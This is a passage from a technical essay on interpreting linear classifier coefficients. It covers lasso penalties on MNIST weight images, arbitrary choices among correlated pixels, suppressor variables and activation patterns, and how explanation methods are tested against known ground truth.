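where w(k) is the class's coefficient at that pixel and w̄ is the average of all the classes' coefficients there, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose the model is undecided between a 7 and a 9, with a probability of 0.5 for each, and that the pixel's coefficient is 0.20 for the 7 and 0.60 for the 9. Full ink raises the logit of the 7 by 0.51, but it raises that of the 9 by 1.53, and the probability of a 7 falls from 0.50 to 0.27. The weight image for 7 would still show the pixel in blue, the colour for positive coefficients.

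Adding the same constant to a pixel's coefficients in all classes changes no prediction, so the penalty determines that constant. *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) derives the constant for each penalty and describes the algorithm behind glmnet, a package for fitting such models in the programming language R. Under ridge, the best constant to subtract is the mean of the pixel's coefficients across the classes. Under the lasso, it is a median, the middle value when the coefficients are sorted.

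Take a pixel whose coefficients for three classes are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their absolute values add up to 3.5. Subtracting the median, 0.5, gives 1.5, 0 and −1.5, which add up to 3.0 in absolute value, so the lasso prefers this version although both make identical predictions. A larger constant would bring one coefficient closer to zero and push two further away, and a smaller one would do the reverse. (The mean is also 0.5 here, so ridge would agree. If the first coefficient were 3.5, the mean would be 1.0, and ridge would settle on 2.5, −0.5 and −2.0, while the lasso would choose 3.0, 0 and −1.5.)

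The second class now has a coefficient of exactly zero, but the pixel still affects its odds against the other two. When the pixel rises by one standard deviation, the odds of the second class against the first fall to 22% of what they were, and its odds against the third grow almost 4.5-fold. The zero only means that the second class's coefficient lies between those of the other two. Likewise, a white pixel in the weight image for 7 can still affect the model's probability of a 7 if another digit has a non-zero coefficient there. A pixel has no influence on the model's predictions only if its coefficients are equal in all classes, which at the lasso's optimum means that they are all zero.

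With ten classes, the constant may not be unique. Suppose the fifth-largest coefficient at some pixel is 0.3 and the sixth-largest is 0.1. Every constant from 0.1 to 0.3 gives the same total penalty, because moving the constant within that range brings it closer to five coefficients and equally far from the other five. Subtracting 0.3 makes the fifth-largest coefficient zero, subtracting 0.1 makes the sixth-largest zero, and subtracting 0.2 makes neither zero. These three models have the same predictions and the same penalty, so nothing in the data or the lasso's objective determines which class's weight image has the white pixel. This ambiguity probably does not arise at most pixels of the MNIST model, because on average only about two and a half of a pixel's ten coefficients are non-zero, and when more than half are zero the median must be zero.

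The median result also provides a test for the ten weight images. At the optimum, zero is a median of each pixel's ten coefficients, so at most five of them can be positive and at most five negative. If a pixel is blue in six of the images, the solver stopped before reaching the optimum.

The difference between two classes' coefficients does not depend on the constant. In the example, the first class's coefficient exceeds the second's by 1.5 both before and after the subtraction. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* describes an equivalent form of the model that uses only such differences, each measured from one reference class. A statement such as "ink here favours a 7 over a 1" is therefore safer than "ink here favours a 7". However, the differences are less sparse than the coefficients themselves. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and if each digit has about 199 non-zero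 coefficients, the difference image for one pair can have almost 400.

### Reading the coefficients together as a picture

A defender of linear models can reply that people should read the coefficients together, not one at a time. The coefficients of a linear MNIST classifier can resemble the digits when arranged as a weight image. In one example, the positive coefficients for 0 form a curved band around an empty centre, and those for 3 follow the curves of a 3. Johnson calls this the visual viewpoint, in which a linear classifier has one template for each class.

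This reading has a mathematical basis, because among all inputs with the same sum of squared values, the one proportional to the weight image gets the highest logit for that class. A ring-shaped weight image for 0 therefore shows that, taken over the whole frame, ink where a 0 usually has it raises the logit for 0. A weight image could also reveal a gross fault, such as a band of large coefficients along a border where no digit should reach. It is also more useful than a single coefficient for judging the effect of a stroke, because a stroke changes many pixels together and a viewer can see the coefficients it would cover.

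The template only approximates a picture of the digit. Because softmax compares the classes, the coefficients reflect what separates a 0 from the other nine digits, and a part that a 0 shares with most of them may hardly show. The template also stays in one place when the digit moves. A viewer who knows what a 0 looks like can recognise a ring in the arrangement of several hundred coefficients, but this doesn't give the 0.20 at row 9, column 14 a meaning of its own. To test whether the shape is recognisable without the caption, one could remove the labels and ask people to match the ten weight images to the ten digits.

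For photographs, even the whole template can misrepresent the class. Johnson shows that the horse template of a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has two heads. This is probably because some horses in the training photographs face left and others face right, and the model has only one template for both. The template still describes the model accurately, because the features of a head on either side do raise the horse score, and a two-headed horse could score higher than any real one.

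Sparsity weakens the template reading further. Only about 199 of the 784 coefficients are non-zero, so three quarters of a weight image is white. A pixel may be white because it never had any ink in the training images, because its class is the middle one at that position, or because the lasso dropped it when a correlated neighbour was already in the model. A gap in the ring is no evidence that a 0 lacks ink there, and a viewer who sees a complete ring is filling in the missing parts. Johnson notes that a squared penalty tends to spread the weights out, which should leave a fuller shape. Mensch says it also gives a more accurate linear model on these digits, so someone who wants to read the coefficients as a template has little reason to choose the lasso.

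## Why does the lasso keep one pixel and drop its neighbour?

The lasso can give a coefficient of zero to a pixel that predicts the class almost as well as the neighbour it keeps. This choice can be arbitrary, which is easiest to see when the two pixels are identical.

### Two identical pixels

Suppose pixels A and B have the same value in every training image, and the best fit needs a combined coefficient of 0.4. The logit depends only on the sum of the two coefficients, so 0.4 and 0, 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2 and 0.2 all give the same predictions. They also have the same lasso penalty, because their absolute values add up to 0.4. Only a split with opposite signs has a larger penalty. For example, the absolute values of 0.6 and −0.2 add up to 0.8. With identical pixels, the result depends on the solver. Coordinate descent, the algorithm behind glmnet, updates one coefficient at a time. In a model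 with only these two pixels, it would give the whole 0.4 to the pixel it reached first and leave the other at zero. SAGA updates all the coefficients together, so if both started at zero, it would change them by the same amount and each would end at 0.2. With ridge, the even split is the only best solution because it minimises the penalty, which is half the sum of the squares. That penalty is 0.04 for 0.2 and 0.2, but 0.08 for 0.4 and 0.

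### Two nearly identical pixels

Real neighbours usually differ a little, so the lasso has some reason to prefer one of them, but the reason can be tiny. Suppose A has a correlation of 0.500 with the label (7 or not 7), B has one of 0.498, and A and B have a correlation of 0.998 with each other. To keep the arithmetic short, take the lasso for ordinary regression, which uses squared error instead of log loss, and rescale all three quantities to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.02, soft-thresholding gives A a coefficient of 0.500 − 0.02 = 0.48. The covariance between B and the part of the label that A leaves unexplained is then

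> 0.498 − 0.998 × 0.48 = 0.019

This is below λ, so B's coefficient is exactly zero. On its own, B would have explained 24.8% of the variance in the label, against 25.0% for A. A zero coefficient therefore means that a pixel adds too little to the pixels already in the model, though it may still be informative on its own.

A different sample of images could reverse the choice. With 500 training images, the difference between the two correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.0025, which is more than the true difference of 0.002. The lasso would keep only A in about 66% of samples, only B in about 11%, and both in the rest. If the two correlations swapped, the lasso coefficients of A and B would change from 0.48 and 0 to 0 and 0.48, while ridge coefficients with the same λ would change only from 0.29 and 0.20 to 0.20 and 0.29. With 5,000 images this reversal would be very rare,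 but the choice could still reverse for pairs of pixels with a smaller difference.

The lasso can keep two correlated neighbours. In this example, it drops B only if B's correlation with the label is lower than A's by at least (1 − r) × (0.5 − λ), where r is the correlation between the two pixels. This threshold is 0.00096 for r = 0.998 and 0.024 for r = 0.95, and at r = 0.95 the lasso would keep both pixels. In a full image, though, several neighbours together can reproduce a pixel that none of them matches alone, so the lasso may still drop it.

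Photographs contain much of this redundancy. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, gave a neural network only an evenly spaced 30% of the pixels in photographs from nine broad classes. The network classified 93.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a network that received every pixel. The pixels it received could evidently replace most of what the missing 70% contributed. A deep network can combine pixels in ways a linear classifier can't, so the result doesn't show how well a linear classifier could make up for the missing pixels.

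### When is the solution unique?

Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (not the Robert Tibshirani who introduced the lasso), worked out when ties like the one between identical pixels can occur. For ordinary regression, a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. All of them make the same predictions on the training data and have the same total penalty, and no two give the same variable opposite signs. They can, however, use different variables. In one problem with five observations and ten variables, two algorithms found these solutions, with zeros for all the variables not shown:

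| Variable | One algorithm | Another algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.893 | −0.893 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.624 |
| 4 | 0.497 | 0 |

The absolute values add up to about 2.39 in both columns. Someone who saw only one column would have called variable 4 important or irrelevant, depending on which software produced it.

If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one, however many variables there are. Tibshirani extends this to other smooth, strictly convex losses. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. If two pixels near the border have ink in only one training image, and it is the same image for both, standardising makes them identical whatever their grey levels were. With Mensch's penalty, both coefficients must be zero at the optimum, but a weaker penalty could make them nonzero, and the solution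 would then not be unique.

For ordinary regression, Tibshirani also shows how to compute the lowest and highest values each coefficient takes across all solutions. A variable whose range excludes zero is in every solution. That range is a safer basis for a claim than one run of a solver, but it covers only one set of training images. In the example of 0.500 and 0.498, each sample has a single solution, yet the selected pixel can change between samples.

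### Would enough data lead to the right pixels?

More data would settle the near-tie between A and B, but the lasso can make other mistakes that no amount of data corrects. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, studied data in which only some inputs have a true effect and asked when the lasso finds exactly those inputs as the sample grows.

Suppose the outcome depends on two uncorrelated pixels, A and B, both with positive true coefficients. Pixel C has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them, perhaps because it lies between them and picks up some ink from both. If the lasso kept A and B and dropped C, the remaining error would have a covariance of exactly λ with A and with B, since that is the condition for any positive coefficient. C is 0.6 × A plus 0.6 × B plus a part unrelated to either, so with enough data its covariance with the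 error would be

> 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ

C's coefficient can be zero only if the sum is at most λ, so C has to enter the model. Changing λ does not keep C out, because the sum changes in proportion to λ. The lasso shrinks the coefficients of A and B below their true values, and C makes up for part of the shortfall. If the true coefficients of A and B had opposite signs, the sum would be 0.6λ − 0.6λ = 0 and the lasso could leave C out.

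The general rule is called the irrepresentable condition. To check it, we fit a linear regression that predicts each irrelevant input from the relevant ones. We then multiply each coefficient by the sign (1 or −1) of the corresponding relevant input's true effect. The condition holds if, for every irrelevant input, these products add up to a number strictly between −1 and 1. Zhao and Yu prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, this condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right inputs as the sample grows.

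They demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated observations, in which an irrelevant input was the sum of two thirds of each of two relevant inputs and a little noise. When the true coefficients were 2 and 3, the lasso picked the irrelevant input first and never dropped it. It came first because its covariance with the outcome was about 3.3, compared with 2 and 3 for the relevant inputs. When the coefficients were −2 and 3, the lasso excluded the irrelevant input at a suitable penalty.

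Zhao and Yu tested how often randomly generated correlation structures meet the condition. With a quarter of the inputs relevant, 72.7% met it when there were 8 inputs, 4.3% when there were 64, and none of 1,000 when there were 256. The MNIST model also keeps about a quarter of the 784 pixels for each digit. But pixels aren't correlated at random. The condition always holds for inputs in a line whose correlation falls by a constant factor with each step, which somewhat resembles a row of pixels.

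Even there, the total can be barely below the limit of 1. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 and an irrelevant pixel sits between two relevant ones, regressing it on them gives coefficients of about 0.497 each, for a total of 0.994. In another simulation by Zhao and Yu, with 100 observations and 32 inputs, the lasso found the right inputs nearly every time only when the total was below about 0.8.

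The lasso can also select irrelevant variables when all the variables are independent. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables, of which 200 had equally strong effects. They started with a very strong penalty and gradually weakened it, so that variables entered the model one after another. On average, the first irrelevant variable entered after only about 32 of the 200 real ones. By the time all 200 were in, about 15% of the selected variables were irrelevant. A regression without a penalty would almost certainly have given the 200 real variables the 200 largest coefficients. Su and colleagues trace the errors mainly to shrinkage, which leaves part of the strong effects unexplained, and this remainder acts like noise. They prove that the problem persists even when the data contain no noise.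 Their result assumes that a fixed share of the variables matter, so it doesn't contradict theorems under which the lasso succeeds when that share is very small.

The label "7" isn't a sum of a few pixel values, so there is no true set of coefficients for the lasso to recover, and it isn't clear which pixels would be the right ones to select. In Su and colleagues' simulations, the lasso made errors even under unusually favourable conditions, with independent inputs and a known right answer. Those results don't establish an error rate for MNIST, but they remove the main reason for treating the lasso's selection of a pixel as evidence that the pixel matters.

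A learning algorithm is stable, roughly, if changing one training example has little effect on how well the resulting model does on any case. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove that an algorithm can't be both sparse and stable, whether or not there is a true set. The lasso is sparse and therefore not stable, while ridge is stable but not sparse. The theorem rules out a guarantee of stability for the lasso, but it doesn't show how often a typical dataset will produce a large change.

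### What happens in brain images

Neuroscientists have studied this problem closely because they often use linear classifiers to find where the brain processes something. A brain scan consists of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. A researcher trains a classifier to tell from the scan what a person was looking at, then displays the coefficients as a map. Neighbouring voxels, like neighbouring pixels, tend to be correlated.

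A model can predict accurately and still produce an unreliable map. *Fast Bootstrapping and Permutation Testing for Assessing Reproducibility and Interpretability* (2013) points out that several whole-brain models can be equally accurate, yet some of them select very different voxels after a small change to the training data. *Model sparsity and brain pattern interpretation of classification models in neuroimaging*, by Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues, examines how the choice of penalty affects both prediction and the reliability of the maps. According to *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, by Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), Rasmussen's group found a trade-off between accuracy and spatial reproducibility. A researcher who sets the penalty only to maximise accuracy may therefore get a less reproducible map. Because of this, Rasmussen and colleagues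 also considered reproducibility when they chose the penalty.

Kia and colleagues define the interpretability of a map as its average similarity to the ideal map over repeated samples of the data. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the maps' coefficient vectors, which is 1 for maps that differ only in overall scale and 0 for maps that share no nonzero coefficients. If one lasso fit keeps only pixel A and another keeps only pixel B, their cosine is 0, although their predictions are nearly identical. The two ridge fits have a cosine of about 0.93. This measure penalises the lasso heavily because it scores a move to the adjacent pixel the same as a move to the other side of the image. A neuroscientist who only wants to know which region is involved might not mind which of the two pixels the lasso keeps.

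A single lasso fit can also make the evidence look more concentrated than it is. If several voxels carry the same signal, the fit may use one and leave the others at zero. One way to find more of them is to set aside the voxels already selected and fit the lasso again to the rest. In *Iterated LASSO reveals highly distributed and variable representations*, Li, Colón and colleagues (2025) applied an iterative selection scheme, using the standard lasso penalty, to whole-brain scans of eight people looking at faces, places or objects. The scheme classified held-out images with 98% accuracy and found signals in about 8% of voxels, many outside the areas that researchers traditionally associate with object recognition.

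The maps also varied widely between the eight participants. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in how and where people's brains encode the information, and note that more complex methods gave similar results. Some of the variation could still come from arbitrary choices among correlated voxels. Comparing maps from different halves of the same person's data would show how much, since differences between people can't affect that comparison.

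### Repairs and what they assume

The simplest fix is the elastic net, which adds a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty. In the example with correlations of 0.500 and 0.498, setting both penalties to 0.02 gives A and B coefficients of 0.28 and 0.19, so both pixels stay in the model. *Fast Sparse Least-Squares Regression with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2015) notes that the elastic net usually performs better than the lasso when variables are highly correlated. Using the elastic net means assuming that correlated pixels should share the credit. It also keeps more pixels, adds a second penalty to tune, and still doesn't use the pixels' positions.

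Stability selection refits the lasso on many random subsamples of the training images and keeps the pixels selected in a large share of the fits. This filters out pixels that entered one fit by chance, but it can also discard useful pixels when they are interchangeable. Suppose four neighbouring pixels carry the same information and each fit selects one of them at random. Each pixel then appears in about 25% of the fits, so a threshold of 60% would discard all four.

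*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) addresses this with the idea of substitutes, inputs that can be swapped without changing the model much. If X₁ and X₂ are substitutes, and so are X₃ and X₄, there are four equally good models with one input from each pair. The paper argues for reporting all four models and the substitutes, and proposes a way to search for stable models instead of stable inputs. For images, a full list of models would soon be too long to read. A digit with two interchangeable pixels at each of 20 places would have 2²⁰, or more than a million, equivalent models. A list of the 20 pairs would be short enough to read and would show which pixels the lasso could just as well have chosen.

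Other penalties use the positions of the pixels. The fused lasso, also known in a closely related form as a total-variation penalty, adds a charge for differences between neighbouring coefficients:

> λ₁ × (sum of |w|) + λ₂ × (sum of |w − w′| over all pairs of neighbouring pixels)

A coefficient of 0.4 on one pixel, surrounded by zeros, differs by 0.4 from each of its four neighbours, so the absolute differences between neighbours sum to 1.6. Spreading the same total over a two-by-two block, with 0.1 on each pixel, reduces that sum to 0.8, because each of the eight outer edges contributes 0.1. The ordinary lasso penalty is the same for both. Adding a penalty on the differences therefore favours patches over isolated pixels and would make a weight image look more like strokes.

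This assumes that neighbouring pixels play similar roles, which is reasonable inside a stroke but less so at its edge, where ink may count for a class on one side and against it on the other. The penalty is also partly responsible for the map's smoothness, so a smooth map isn't independent evidence that the class depends on smooth patches. *The Generalized Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ali and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that solutions to this kind of problem are also unique with probability one under fairly weak conditions, but those conditions too require continuous data.

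The group lasso selects whole groups of inputs, which only helps if someone can define sensible groups in advance. Fixed groups of pixels would hardly work for photographs, because the object's position varies from image to image.

### Selecting regions instead of pixels

Vandenhirtz and Vogt avoid fixed groups by choosing regions separately for each image. Their method, P2P, first divides the image into about 100 superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. One neural network selects some of these patches, and another classifies the image with the rest blacked out. During training, P2P penalises selections that exceed a randomly varying limit on the share of pixels. For a new image, it raises the limit step by step until the classifier reaches a set probability, usually 0.99.

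The table shows accuracy in per cent. The share of pixels is an average for P2P, and the evenly spaced selection keeps the same share.

| Images | Pixels kept | All pixels | Evenly spaced pixels | Regions (P2P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.5 |
| COCO-10 (everyday scenes) | 40% | 89.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| ImageNet-9 (nine broad classes) | 30% | 94.5 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 50% | 71.2 | 70.7 | 68.7 |

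The evenly spaced pixels do about as well as P2P on CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet, so high accuracy with few pixels can't by itself show that a method found the important ones. The CIFAR-10 result is especially weak evidence of this because the experiment enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels across. Each original pixel became about 49, so keeping a fifth of the enlarged image's pixels would preserve nearly all the original information.

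The evidence for regions therefore has to come from other tests. Although P2P received no object outlines in training, 47.0% of the pixels it kept on COCO-10 lay on the labelled object, compared with 25.5% for a random selection. On ImageNet-9 the figures were 69.3% and 38.5%. Vandenhirtz and Vogt also tested restoring the most important pixels first, starting from a black image, and P2P recovered its original predictions with fewer pixels than the competing methods.

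A competing method called COMET shows why the second test is necessary. It dims the less important pixels instead of removing them, and its masks also fall on the object more often than chance. But inverting the masks, so that the supposedly important pixels were dimmed instead, only lowered accuracy on COCO-10 from 88.4% to 88.0%, so the network could evidently still use the dimmed pixels.

P2P assumes that the superpixels correspond to meaningful parts, and it gives up the main advantage of a linear model. A user knows which regions the classifier received, but the classifier is still a deep network with no readable coefficient for each region. The selection itself could also carry information, since earlier researchers found that a selecting network can encode the answer in the pattern of what it keeps. (LIME, a post-hoc method, also works with superpixels but fits a sparse linear model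 to them.)

### Are the selected pixels the most informative ones?

LassoNet keeps pixel selection but replaces the linear classifier with a neural network. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, add a direct linear connection from each input to the output, alongside the usual hidden layers. A lasso penalty applies to the coefficients θ of these direct connections, and every weight W from input j into the first hidden layer must satisfy

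> |W| ≤ M × |θⱼ|

If θⱼ is zero, all of pixel j's weights into the hidden layer must also be zero, so the pixel has no effect on the network's output. With M = 0, the hidden layers have no effect and the model is an ordinary lasso, while a very large M effectively removes the constraint. LassoNet, unlike P2P, selects one set of pixels for the whole dataset.

Lemhadri and colleagues used it to tell handwritten 5s from 6s with 220 pixels, which they describe as the most informative. They measured a pixel's importance by setting it to full ink and recording the average increase in the predicted probability of a 6. The pixels at the lower left scored highest, which makes sense because a 6 usually has ink there to close its loop and a 5 usually doesn't. But like a coefficient, this measure describes a change to one pixel alone, which ordinary handwriting rarely produces.

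Their comparison on all ten digits better tests whether the selected pixels are informative. Each method selected 50 pixels, and a new network with one hidden layer then learned to classify the digits from those pixels alone.

| Selection method | Accuracy with 50 pixels |
|---|---|
| LassoNet | 0.873 |
| Principal feature analysis | 0.873 |
| HSIC-Lasso | 0.870 |
| Fisher score | 0.813 |
| (All 784 pixels) | 0.928 |

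Principal feature analysis does as well as LassoNet, although it selects pixels using only how they vary together, without the labels. The Fisher score rates each pixel separately by how well it distinguishes the classes, which is probably closest to what people mean by an informative pixel, but it produces the worst set. This is likely because the best individual pixels are often neighbours that carry the same information. A good set needs pixels that complement each other, so it may leave out many that are more informative on their own.

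The selected pixels are therefore more accurately described as "a set of pixels that predicts well" than as "the most informative pixels". Lemhadri and colleagues caution that LassoNet provides no measure of statistical significance and advise users to validate the selected inputs by other means. They also accept single pixels as meaningful inputs only when the images are aligned, as in MNIST. Even then, we can infer little about a pixel's own relationship to the class from its being in a useful set, since a pixel can help by cancelling noise in another one.

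## Can a pixel get weight without carrying information about the class?

A pixel that is statistically unrelated to the class can still get a large coefficient, and two pixels are enough to show how. Suppose a camera above a conveyor belt has to tell pale tiles from dark ones, under a lamp whose brightness fluctuates. Pixel 1 shows the tile, and pixel 2 shows the bare belt beside it. Let s be 1 for a pale tile and −1 for a dark one, with both kinds equally common, and let d be the lamp's deviation from its usual brightness. In suitable units,

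> pixel 1 = s + d
>
> pixel 2 = d

(Lighting really multiplies brightness, but if we take logarithms of the pixel values the product becomes a sum.)

A reading of 0.5 at pixel 1 could come from a pale tile in dim light (1 − 0.5) or a dark tile in bright light (−1 + 1.5). Pixel 2, which shows the belt, distinguishes these cases because it reads −0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Pixel 1 minus pixel 2 is exactly s, so the perfect linear predictor has coefficients of 1 and −1. The coefficients are equal in size, but pixel 2 alone can't distinguish the tiles because the lamp fluctuates in the same way over both kinds.

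Statisticians call an input like pixel 2 a suppressor. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the thing to be recognised could act as suppressors in image classification, but they don't measure how common such suppressors are.

The uninformative input can even get the larger coefficient. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed two classes whose averages differ by 3 in one input and not at all in the other. The noise in the two inputs is negatively correlated. The best possible classifier gives the uninformative input twice the coefficient of the informative one, with the same sign, so neither size nor sign identifies the suppressor. Based on their numbers, adding the uninformative input cuts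 the error rate from about 7% to about 1%.

Few real pixels are completely unrelated to the class. Suppose a pale tile reflects a little light onto the belt, so that pixel 2 is 0.2s + d. A bright belt is then weak evidence for a pale tile, but the perfect predictor, 1.25 × pixel 1 − 1.25 × pixel 2, gives pixel 2 a negative weight. Someone who reads the −1.25 as "brightness here counts against a pale tile" correctly describes how the model uses pixel 2, but not how pixel 2 is related to pale tiles in the data. On MNIST, pixels like this are probably more common than pixels unrelated to the class, because most pixels near the middle of the frame have some association with the digit.

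### The lasso keeps the second pixel

The lasso can give weight to a pixel that is useless on its own. With a very strong penalty, it excludes pixel 2, because pixel 2 has no covariance with s. But once pixel 1 has entered the model with a coefficient w₁, the remaining error is s − w₁(s + d), and pixel 2 can cancel the −w₁d term.

To see how much of pixel 2 survives, let d have a variance of 1, like s, and take half the mean squared error plus the lasso penalty:

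> ½[(1 − w₁)² + (w₁ + w₂)²] + λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

The first square is the part of s that the model misses, and the second is the part of d that it lets through. For a positive w₁ and a negative w₂, the slope with respect to w₂ is zero when w₁ + w₂ = λ. Putting that into the condition for w₁ gives 1 − w₁ = 2λ, so the solution is

> w₁ = 1 − 2λ, w₂ = 3λ − 1

as long as λ is below 1/3. At λ = 0.1 the coefficients are 0.8 and −0.7. The lasso does shrink the suppressor faster than the informative pixel, and from λ = 1/3 upwards it drops pixel 2 entirely. By then the mean squared error has risen from 0 to 0.56, when always guessing the average would give an error of 1. Anyone who chooses λ for accurate prediction will therefore keep the suppressor.

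### From coefficients to an activation pattern

The remedy that Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2013 relies on the distinction between backward and forward models. A classifier is a backward model, which goes from the pixels to the class. A forward model describes how each pixel varies with the class. The numbers in a forward model can show where the signal is, while a classifier's coefficients serve both to pick up the signal and to cancel the noise.

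For a linear classifier with one output, the conversion is short:

> activation pattern = covariance matrix of the pixels × coefficients

The full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which only rescales the pattern. Each entry in the pattern is the covariance between one pixel and the model's output. In the tile example, pixel 1 has a variance of 2, pixel 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. For the perfect predictor, the entry for pixel 1 is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the entry for pixel 2 is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The pattern (1, 0) correctly shows that only pixel 1 contains the signal.

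The lasso at λ = 0.1 gives the two pixels weights of 0.8 and −0.7, so the model's output is 0.8 × (s + d) − 0.7 × d, or 0.8s + 0.1d. The pixels' covariances with this output are (0.9, 0.1). Pixel 2's covariance is not zero because a tenth of the lamp's fluctuation, d, remains in the output.

| λ | Coefficients | Mean squared error | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8, −0.7 | 0.05 | 0.9, 0.1 |
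| 0.2 | 0.6, −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.3, 0 | 0.58 | 0.6, 0.3 |

The last row is a problem for reading the pattern as a description of the model. The lasso now ignores pixel 2, yet the pattern gives it half as much as pixel 1, because the output is 0.3 × (s + d) and nothing cancels the lamp any more. Haufe and colleagues warn that a pattern's quality depends on how well the model extracts the signal, so they advise checking the model's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. Computing each pixel's covariance with the true label instead of the output avoids the leftover noise and gives exactly (1, 0) for every λ, but that calculation no longer involves the classifier.

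The method also assumes that the forward model is linear and that any variation in the pixels not explained by the output is uncorrelated with the output. Haufe and colleagues prove that exactly one forward model meets these conditions for a given classifier. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so a pixel that varies more in one class than in the other, but has the same average in both, would get an entry of zero if the covariance were computed with the true label. The coefficients can be used in place of the pattern only if the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, but neighbouring pixels are correlated.

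The test of the conversion used 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from an 8 by 8 grid of channels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A much stronger distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. The table shows the average correlation between each method's map and the true map of the signal.

| Map | Correlation with the true map |
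|---|---|
| Coefficients, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Coefficients, lasso | 0.65 |
| Coefficients, ridge | 0.76 |
| Activation patterns of all three models | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the coefficient maps had large values in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These values were so stable from one dataset to the next that they would have passed a significance test. Repeating an analysis therefore doesn't reveal a suppressor, although it can reveal the lasso's arbitrary choices between neighbours. If someone believes the signal occupies only a few places, Haufe and colleagues suggest putting the lasso penalty on the pattern instead of the coefficients.

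### How brain imaging met the problem

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain the problem to neuroscientists with pairs of voxels. If only one voxel carries the signal and the noise in the two is independent, a map of the coefficients identifies the informative voxel. If the noise is correlated, a linear classifier gives the uninformative voxel a negative coefficient to cancel the noise, but testing each voxel separately still identifies the informative one.

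Their simplest advice is to interpret a classifier's accuracy, not its coefficients. A researcher can train a separate classifier on each small region and map where the accuracy is above chance. For the tiles, a classifier that received only pixel 2 would perform at chance, correctly indicating that pixel 2 alone carries no information about the class. A classifier that received both pixels would do better than one that received only pixel 1, but its accuracy wouldn't show why. The map also describes many small classifiers, so it can't explain the decisions of one that uses the whole image.

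The activation pattern is now routinely used in this field. In *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 28 adults who chose between familiar and novel options, and converted their classifiers' coefficients to activation patterns before comparing brain regions. They explain that raw coefficients can be large at places with no relevant signal because they cancel correlated noise. They also write that the conversion ensures that the results reflect genuine activity. It can't guarantee this, because the classifiers had a ridge penalty and a penalised model can leave noise in its output, as the 0.1 at pixel 2 shows.

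### Tests with a known answer

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (XAI means "explainable AI"), Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) made images for which they knew the correct importance map, since nobody knows it for a real photograph. They called a pixel important only if it was statistically associated with the class. Their images had 8 by 8 pixels and the same corner arrangement as the 2013 simulation, with a distractor and correlated noise laid over the signal. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers without a penalty on 800 images from each dataset, and applied more than a dozen explanation methods to the classifiers.

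The main score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen important pixel above a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right, but LIME and two methods that shuffle a pixel's values between images had levelled off at about 0.6. The activation pattern and three related methods came close to 1. Some methods rated the corner that contained only the distractor above the corner that contained only the signal.

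The activation pattern's near-perfect score is unsurprising, because a pixel in these images is defined as important if it covaries with the class, and the pattern measures almost exactly that. The low scores are more informative, because they show how far a method's output can be from what many users take it to mean. Wilming and colleagues don't claim that the same numbers would hold elsewhere, and they say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate.

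Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues later used algebra instead of simulation. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), they derived what popular explanation methods return for a best possible classifier with one informative input and one suppressor. The same calculations are easy to do for the tile example with coefficients 1 and −1.

| Method | What it measures | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
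|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of one pixel | 1 | −1 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in error when the pixel's coefficient becomes zero | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the pixel's values between images | 4 | 2 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change to the image that reverses the decision | Changes | Changes equally |
| M-plot | Average output among images with a given value at the pixel | Rises | Flat |
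| Activation pattern | Covariance of the pixel with the output | 1 | 0 |

In the paper's example, LIME, integrated gradients, partial dependence plots and the usual forms of SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, also give the suppressor a non-zero score. FIRM, which measures how much the M-plot's average varies, gives it zero, as does a version of SHAP's underlying method that uses each input's correlation with the class. The methods that give zero all account for how the inputs vary together in the data. Most of the others in effect change one pixel while holding the rest fixed, or let the pixels vary independently.

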